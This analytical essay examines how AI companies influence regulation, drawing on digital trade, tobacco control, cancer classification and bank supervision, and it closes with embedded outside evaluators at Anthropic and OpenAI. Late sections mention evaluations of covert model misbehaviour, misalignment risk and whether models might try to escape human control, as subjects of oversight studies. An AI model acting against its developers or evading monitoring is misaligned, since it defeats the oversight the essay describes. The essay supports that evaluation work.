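Trade was also a major public issue in 2016, when Donald Trump campaigned against the TPP, but his negotiators later kept its digital chapter and made parts of it stronger. The public debate was about jobs and factories, and few voters knew that the agreement covered source code. High public concern about AI probably makes it harder for companies to win big public votes, such as one on overriding state laws, but it does much less to stop them from shaping the details of a technical standard.

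### Companies against companies

The AI industry's spending on both sides of elections goes mostly through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. Gage, using a different tracker, gives a total of $72.3 million. Groups that want more safeguards or are hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million of that, well over half.

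The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and the Anthropic-backed Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million into safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported shortly before the vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Spending on candidates who would win anyway rarely changes a result, but it may make the winners more willing to meet with the group. If that was the purpose, the group was moving from public political fights back to quiet lobbying.

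Technology companies had opponents in trade too, such as the film studios. But no large technology company campaigned against the data flow clauses the way Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws. In AI, this disagreement within the industry gives legislators access to expertise from more than one side.

Some AI developers also ask governments to regulate them, whereas the trade campaign asked governments to limit what they could regulate. But a company risks little by asking for regulation in general. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that American officials had let industry expertise lead their approach to AI safety, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047 even though the bill was narrow. A company's position on a specific proposal is therefore more informative than its general support for regulation.

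Companies that disagree in public, even in elections, may also agree on particular clauses. Google and Microsoft are competitors, but they sent EU governments identical wording on discrimination for the Code of Practice. Anthropic helped fund the opponents of Leading the Future, but its own draft bill would have overridden several state laws, and overriding state laws is one of Leading the Future's main aims.

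### What security agencies want

Trade negotiators mostly saw American technology companies as exporters to help. Security agencies also buy AI, and they may want things a developer doesn't want to provide. In early 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a penalty that a captured regulator would be unlikely to impose. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* places the case in a wider debate over autonomous weapons, intelligence work and contracts that permit "any lawful use".

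Bauerle Danzman (2025) argues that businesses are least able to organise opposition when a government treats a rule as a matter of national security and the rule's cost is unknown. AI regulation often meets both conditions. US limits on AI chip exports, which began in October 2022, show that security aims can produce binding rules. But the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the agency responsible for these controls is underfunded and has outdated computer systems, despite bipartisan support in Congress.

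The same concerns can help companies avoid regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds both companies and governments arguing that countries must give up safety oversight to win an AI race, a claim it calls "Regulation Sacrifice." A senator made a milder version of this argument about trade in 2023, when he called the American withdrawal at the WTO a win for China.

The public also may not benefit when a security agency gets its way. An agency might force a company to accept a military use that the company considers unsafe, or block a rule that would slow deployment of a useful system. The trade history helps little in predicting these conflicts, because companies and trade officials mostly wanted the same thing.

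### Do AI companies want to shut out competitors?

Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition", meaning rules that keep other companies out of a market. He rejects, as a general account of the sector, the common suspicion that large AI companies ask for safety rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them.

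He offers little evidence. His footnote cites an article by the legal scholar Lina Khan, who argued that Amazon had planned its growth around existing antitrust law. One company's skilful use of existing rules doesn't show how often companies ask for new ones.

The record mostly supports him anyway. The digital trade clauses restrict governments and don't shield any company from competition. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, while a law that protected them from competition would have to burden their smaller rivals instead. Few of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mentioned effects on competition.

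Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, seems to disagree with Ball. He argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench established companies, and that the largest companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. But his claim is mainly about the effects of such laws, while Ball's is about what companies ask for. The two can differ, since a rule with high compliance costs can protect a large company that lobbied against it.

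Ball also accepts that companies often shape rules subtly, and that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. His claim counts against Stigler's kind of capture but not against the corrosive kind, in which companies weaken rules, as most documented AI lobbying has tried to do.

### Is safety language a way to avoid oversight?

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry about weak rules rather than rules that shield established companies from competitors. They argue that companies use protective technologies to influence the law in two ways. A company can use technology to move its activities outside an existing law, for instance by training on synthetic data that may not count as personal data. It can also use safety practices to influence laws that don't exist yet.

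Their main example of the second is safety evaluations, the tests that developers run to find dangerous capabilities. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a voluntary framework based on them looks sufficient.
2. When legislators propose binding rules, companies call the science of evaluation "nascent". Dario Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
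3. Companies fund academic research and support government testing institutes to improve the science, which gives the voluntary frameworks more authority in the meantime.

Yew and Judge compare the result to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate their own bonds. They don't argue that safety techniques fail to protect anyone. A safety test can find a real danger and also help a company argue that no law is necessary.

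The first two steps are less contradictory than they appear, because a test may be good enough for a developer to use in deciding whether to slow down but still change too quickly for legislators to write it into a statute. The argument also relies largely on companies' public statements, which can't show whether a company funded research to delay a law, to make its models safer, or both.

Later events are a better test of whether safety frameworks prevent binding rules. They did not in California and New York, which now require large developers to publish such frameworks by law. But these laws mostly require what leading developers were already doing, and legislators dropped stronger provisions, such as a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. So safety practices seem to shape regulation, but it is too strong to say they prevent it.

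Yew and Judge also describe a clearer request from 2021, when Google asked the EU to specify that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, which it said was important for innovation. The final act exempts free and open-source systems, except for high-risk systems and some other uses. The exemption matches Google's request, but it also benefits universities and small developers, and legislators could have wanted it for their sake.

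Ball's claim is compatible with Yew and Judge's. AI companies have seldom asked for rules that only they could meet, and they have often preferred rules that required little they weren't already doing. Their willingness to accept tests designed by others, with a regulator that can stop a release, would help show whether they use safety language mainly to avoid oversight. Anthropic's October draft suggested that the company would not accept such an arrangement, but Amodei's December post suggested that it might.

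### Four predictions

If quiet politics works in AI roughly as it did in trade, the following should happen.

1. Congress will not pass a law before January 2029 that overrides state AI laws more broadly than the FRONTIER Act would. This is the safest of the four predictions, because Democrats will control both chambers and could block such a law for reasons unrelated to public attention.

2. The harmonised standards for high-risk AI that the Commission approves before December 2027 will tell companies how to look for bias without setting a numerical limit on it. Few voters follow JTC 21, and the committee depends heavily on company expertise. A standard that set a maximum difference in error rates between men and women, for example, would prove this wrong.

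3. Any change to the USMCA's digital chapter by the July 2028 review will favour companies, probably by protecting model weights, while the public argument is about cars and dairy. The prediction fails if the three governments restore the exception for data storage rules with a public purpose, or give inspectors a clear right to examine weights before a product goes on sale. If they leave the chapter alone, it remains untested.

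4. When the Commission next revises the Code of Practice, it will weaken provisions that the leading developers jointly oppose more often than provisions on which they publicly disagree. Researchers could check this by comparing the drafts with the companies' submissions. If the Commission weakens both kinds equally often, competition between AI companies is a poorer safeguard than their election spending suggests.

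## Which institutional designs have resisted industry influence?

AI companies check each other only where they disagree, so the public also needs institutions that can resist them when they agree. Two examples from privacy law are the EU's top court and the exception that stops EU trade agreements from restricting data protection measures. Governments have created others in trade policy, public health and banking. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, copying the way examiners work inside large banks.

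### New Zealand's tribunal

In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which still imposes duties on New Zealand's government. Since 1975 the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry, has heard Māori complaints that the government breached the treaty. The government can reject most of the Tribunal's findings, but it has to do so in public. Trade officials may therefore have to defend a clause in a trade agreement before people who have no stake in exports.

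The inquiry into the TPP began in 2016, according to RNZ's *Waitangi Tribunal finds Crown failed to meet Treaty obligations*. Mediation settled the complaints about secrecy and about how officials had consulted Māori, but left the e-commerce chapter unresolved. A judge and five other members heard evidence on that chapter over three days in November 2020, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *The Report on the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2021). The claimants worried about mātauranga Māori, or traditional Māori knowledge, much of which now exists as data. If a treaty lets companies move and store data wherever they like, a later government may find it hard to give Māori control over it.

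The government relied on the CPTPP's exceptions, including one that New Zealand puts in all its trade agreements, which lets it favour Māori whatever the other clauses require. In November 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal found that relying on exceptions fell short of the government's duty. Its *Tribunal releases report on CPTPP* describes the risks to Māori interests as "significant". The foreign ministry's own *Wai 2522 E-Commerce Report* notes that the Tribunal blamed a lack of understanding among those who negotiated for the Crown. They had accepted a standard text without seeing what it meant for people outside trade policy, rather than giving in to lobbyists.

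The Tribunal's finding seems to have changed the next agreement. Britain and New Zealand signed a trade deal in February 2022 that has no source code clause, although Britain's deal with Australia has one. Sam Lowe, in Most Favoured Nation, attributes the omission to the Tribunal. The timing is consistent with this, but his evidence is that he "asked around". He also doubts that the omission matters much, since New Zealand doesn't seem to demand source code from anyone.

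The gap also didn't last. New Zealand accepted a source code clause in its agreement with the EU, signed in 2023. It also never left the CPTPP or reopened that agreement's e-commerce chapter. Britain joined the CPTPP in December 2024, so its source code clause now seems to apply between Britain and New Zealand anyway.

Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a Māori body that grew out of the inquiry, has probably remained important for longer than the missing clause. It works with trade officials during negotiations, and still argues, in its paper *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade*, that digital trade rules breach the Treaty. One of its leaders, Moana Maniapoto, gave officials "credit for trying" in a statement on Scoop, but complained that the British deal's chapter on Māori trade had "no teeth".

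The Tribunal did not recommend the freeze on negotiations that the claimants wanted. Stirling, writing for a farming newspaper, asked whether farmers would lose out if trading partners responded to stronger protection of Māori data by opening their markets less. Britain signed without the clause, so farmers can't have lost much market access in that case. A larger partner might demand bigger concessions. Few countries could copy the design in full, because it depends on a founding treaty with a people who can hold the state to it.

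### Rebalancing the American advisers

American trade law requires the president to appoint the Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations, a top-level group of outside advisers that broadly represents the economy. For almost fifty years, most of its members came from business. The Biden administration then appointed enough people from unions, non-profits, universities and state government to give the committee its first non-corporate majority, according to Common Dreams. These advisers could object to a clause while negotiators could still change it.

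The reform reached one of 27 committees. Business representatives still dominated 25 of the others, and held 40 percent of the seats even on the committee for trade and the environment. The new majority on the reformed committee may not have caused Katherine Tai's decision in October 2023 to drop the data and source code proposals at the WTO. Tai's office also ran that committee, so her doubts about the old policy could explain both the new majority and the decision.

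The new majority had no protection from the next president, who could appoint whomever he liked. It isn't clear whether the committee has kept its balance since January 2025. If it has, that did not stop USTR from again asking trading partners for promises about source code in autumn 2025.

Unions had learned earlier that a seat on an advisory committee can bring little influence. They hold every seat on the Labor Advisory Committee, which opposed the TPP in 2015, but the Obama administration signed the agreement two months later. Unions won stronger enforcement of labour rights in the USMCA in 2019, after House Democrats made it a condition of their votes. Access to the text helped the union advisers know what to ask for, but they got it because Democrats could withhold those votes.

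### Keeping tobacco companies at a distance

Public health officials have gone much further and tried to limit contact with an industry. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 members. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. The drafters included it because investigators had reported in 2000 that tobacco companies had spent years trying to undermine the WHO's own work. The investigators had read internal company documents released through American lawsuits.

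Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is only one sentence long, so the treaty's members agreed guidelines for applying it in 2008. The guidelines assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, preferably in public, and should publish a record of the meeting. Governments should also turn down partnerships with the industry and refuse to accept voluntary codes as a substitute for law. A government that applied these guidelines to AI could not have negotiated the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

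Most countries have done little of this. In a 2017 study, Gary Fooks and colleagues checked 155 countries against 24 of the guidelines' recommendations and found that governments had implemented 16 percent of them. Much of that 16 percent came from older conflict-of-interest rules that were unrelated to tobacco and left out many of the relevant officials. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile, recorded more countries worsening than improving in 2023.

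The Philippines has one of the strictest rules on contact between officials and industry. Since 2010 its civil service has forbidden officials to deal with tobacco companies unless regulation requires it. But an earlier law had given the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control, and had put the trade department in the chair. Health officials who avoided tobacco lobbyists elsewhere could still meet one on the committee. When only one ministry takes a contact rule seriously, the rule's main effect is to send companies to a different ministry. In digital trade, that would have been USTR.

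It is harder to tell whether Article 5.3 works where governments follow it. A 2017 study of 126 countries found that smoking fell faster where governments had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures, such as high taxes and smoking bans. This supports the convention as a whole, but the study did not test Article 5.3 separately. A government that raises tobacco taxes sharply was probably already resisting the industry, so its resistance may not be due to the rule.

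The premise also fits AI poorly. A tobacco regulator loses little by not talking to cigarette companies, because independent scientists understand smoking well and governments don't want to improve cigarettes. An AI regulator needs companies to tell it what unreleased models can do, and governments want many AI products. Publishing a record of every meeting would be easier to apply to AI than avoiding meetings, because the regulator would lose no information.

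### Who may vote on what causes cancer

The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer, in Lyon, deals with the same problem by treating a person's expertise separately from their right to take part in decisions. It convenes scientists to judge whether substances such as asbestos or processed meat cause cancer. Before each meeting, the scientists declare their financial interests and the agency publishes their names. It sorts the scientists roughly as follows.

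| Role | Can have a conflicting interest? | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Working group member | No | Draft the text and vote on the classification |
| Invited specialist | Yes | Share knowledge and answer questions, but not draft the evaluation of cancer data or vote |
| Observer, for instance from a company | Yes | Attend, and speak when the chair allows it |

The group may also use only evidence that the public can read. A company can't tip the result with a confidential study.

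The agency tightened these rules in the 2000s after critics, including one of its former directors, accused it of letting industry consultants influence its verdicts. In 2015, under the new rules, seventeen scientists classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. Its maker, Monsanto, campaigned hard against the finding, and Republicans in the US House of Representatives questioned the agency's American funding, but the agency did not withdraw the classification.

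The Lyon agency's resistance to pressure does not prove that its conclusion was right. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the EU's food safety authority both reached the opposite conclusion. In 2019, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the American and Lyon reviews on whether the weedkiller glyphosate damages genes. The American regulator had relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99 percent of which found no damage. The Lyon agency had relied mostly on published studies, 70 percent of which found some damage. The gap is consistent with company money influencing results, but journals also prefer to publish positive findings. Benbrook had also worked as a paid expert for people suing over glyphosate.

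The ban on unpublished evidence also kept the group from considering relevant data. The group's chair knew of new data from a large American study of farmers that showed no clear link with the cancer in question, but the researchers had not published them. The rules cover participants' interests before a meeting but not afterward. Soon after the verdict, the meeting's invited specialist became a consultant to lawyers who were preparing to sue.

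### Paying for the other side

Instead of excluding companies, an institution can balance the debate by paying someone to answer them. In a 1991 article on "tripartism", Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to go to court. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If the group became too lenient with companies, a rival could compete to replace it.

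American electricity regulation comes fairly close to resisting industry influence. Most states pay for a consumer advocate who examines utilities' requests to raise prices and can challenge them with expert witnesses. In a 2014 article, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller studied decades of these cases and found that regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits where an advocate took part. Advocates have a clear task in these cases, the requested and approved prices are public, and the regulator has to give reasons that a court can review.

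Results are less clear where representatives can only advise. American insurance regulators pay for a few dozen consumer representatives to travel to the meetings where the regulators write model laws. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who was one of these representatives, argued in Carpenter and Moss's book that programmes of this kind can limit capture. He knew the programme first hand, but his involvement may have biased his judgment. The regulators choose the representatives, so they can pass over candidates they expect to be difficult.

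The EU-funded consumer and union experts on JTC 21 also have no vote. A government that wanted an AI equivalent of the electricity advocate would have to pay for people who can test a model, and AI companies offer the same people far higher salaries.

### Examiners inside banks

At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year. They can legally see the banks' records and question their staff, and the examiners' agencies can order the banks to change what they do. The examiners learn things a visitor would miss, but they also spend more time with the banks' employees than with their own colleagues. In James Kwak's account of cultural capture, this is how people come to see an industry's interest as the public's.

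Several cases suggest that supervisors can become too deferential to the banks they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. Beim's interviewees described too much deference to banks, and one said that within weeks "I saw the capture set in". Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings in which colleagues hesitated to press the bank over a deal they found dubious. The New York Fed, which had dismissed Segarra, disputed her account. In 2012, about 65 examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase while its London traders ran up losses of more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs.

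These are the failures that became public, so they can't show what examiners usually achieve. Broader studies are more favourable:

- Gopalan, Kalda and Manela looked at banks after the national bank regulator closed a field office that had supervised them. The banks borrowed more, paid out more cash and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby.
- Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get the most attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that rank lower in theirs. The closely watched banks held safer loans and were no less profitable.
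- Agarwal and colleagues used the fact that federal and state examiners take turns at many smaller banks. Federal examiners were about twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. State examiners seemed more worried about the local economy, and the study found no sign that hopes of a job at a bank explained their leniency.

Closeness therefore seems to help more than it harms, on average. None of these studies tracks individual examiners over the years to see whether they become more lenient, which is what critics of resident examiners fear most. Rotating staff is the usual remedy, but the agency then loses some of the knowledge that made residence useful. Taking turns with another regulator, as in the last study, helps expose leniency because each team's ratings can be compared with the other's.

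Access also achieves little if nobody acts on what the examiners find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The case for this access is strong. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointed out that evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Some of the worst dangers could arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally, and these dangers depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

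Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment, desks and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators' position differs from a bank examiner's in almost every respect.

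| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | The company's own commitment | An agreement for a four-month pilot |
| What they can see | Whatever supervision requires | Much of what an employee sees | Selected material on four agreed claims about covert misbehaviour by models |
| Publication | Findings mostly stay confidential | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports |
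| What the company can remove | Not applicable | Confidential information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

Bank examiners have power but mostly work in secret. The AI evaluators can publish their findings but can't make anyone act on them, so nearly all their influence comes from the right to publish and depends on the rules for redaction. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not silence the evaluators, but although it can't block their conclusions, it can keep them from publishing evidence.

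OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of them. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR can choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but concludes that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access.

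### What METR published

METR published its harshest verdict on Anthropic under the older, weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written about itself in August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

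The review, published on 20 October, examined the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and causes a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call this risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in the risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

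That last detail is the best evidence so far that inside information changes an evaluator's judgement. Anthropic deserves credit for not blocking the review. But a veto is a poor arrangement, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

The reports of 5 November came from the closer arrangement and had a different problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees and included about fifteen interviews. The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They guessed that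 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

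METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outside reviewers are there to raise this kind of disagreement, because a company has an obvious reason to interpret its own threshold in its favor.

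Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. That pilot was about misbehaving models, though. Information about how fast a company's research is moving is worth more to its competitors, and a government would need it most if it wanted to slow the industry down.

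### How independent are the evaluators?

SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks and answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would usually have to decline the job. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

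Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments but does accept access and free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges replies that tokens are worth a lot of money. Some of METR's funding also came through a programme whose main donor has backers who invested in Anthropic, although Gyges admits having no proof that anyone arranged this deliberately.

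Much of this is right, but METR's October review was harsher than this argument predicts. In May METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of low risk from automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Evaluators who mainly wanted to please their friends would be unlikely to have published either review. The evidence from banks also suggests that the harm from closeness takes time to develop, and METR's team has been inside Anthropic for only a few months. Anthropic's power to end the access is harder to answer, because an evaluator who fears losing access might leave out a criticism, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

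Accenture, Anthropic's other large partner, is more exposed to industry influence. Anthropic hired the consultancy in September to evaluate its models from inside the company, and expects each of them to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so its customers include both the developer it evaluates and companies that use AI. Anthropic seems aware that paying its own evaluator is a problem, since it conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

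More independence wouldn't solve everything, because evaluators lack an agreed standard. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that many researchers can debate it. If she is right, the redactions matter more than they would in banking, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's judgement while experts still disagree about how to assess the risk.

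### Expertise and accountability

Critics of insulating officials from an industry usually object that the officials end up knowing too little and answering to nobody. The cancer agency's scientists, for example, had to ignore a relevant study. The European Commission would run a similar risk if it wrote common specifications for AI itself. The loss of expertise could be severe because a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about the strongest models.

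The objection is weaker against designs that let companies give evidence but not make decisions. An invited specialist in Lyon can explain a study but can't vote on it. An electricity company can give a regulator as much evidence as it likes, but the regulator also hears from someone paid to find mistakes in it. These designs take money and time, but officials can still learn what the companies know.

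Insulated bodies are harder to hold accountable. Voters did not choose the members of the Waitangi Tribunal or the scientists in Lyon, and an insulated body can follow its own preferences, or those of another interest group, as easily as the public's. The Tribunal limits this problem by leaving the final decision to ministers, who then have to explain it. Laws on access to documents help too, though often years late. Elected politicians can also remove a body's insulation when it gets in their way. American presidents, for example, can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

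METR has no comparable link to elected politicians. In late November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

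A bank cannot decide by itself which authorities may read an examiner's findings. A law could make that decision for AI by letting a few officials with security clearance see the complete report, much as American trade advisers see negotiating texts that the public can't. Companies would then have a strong interest in who got clearance, as they did in trade.
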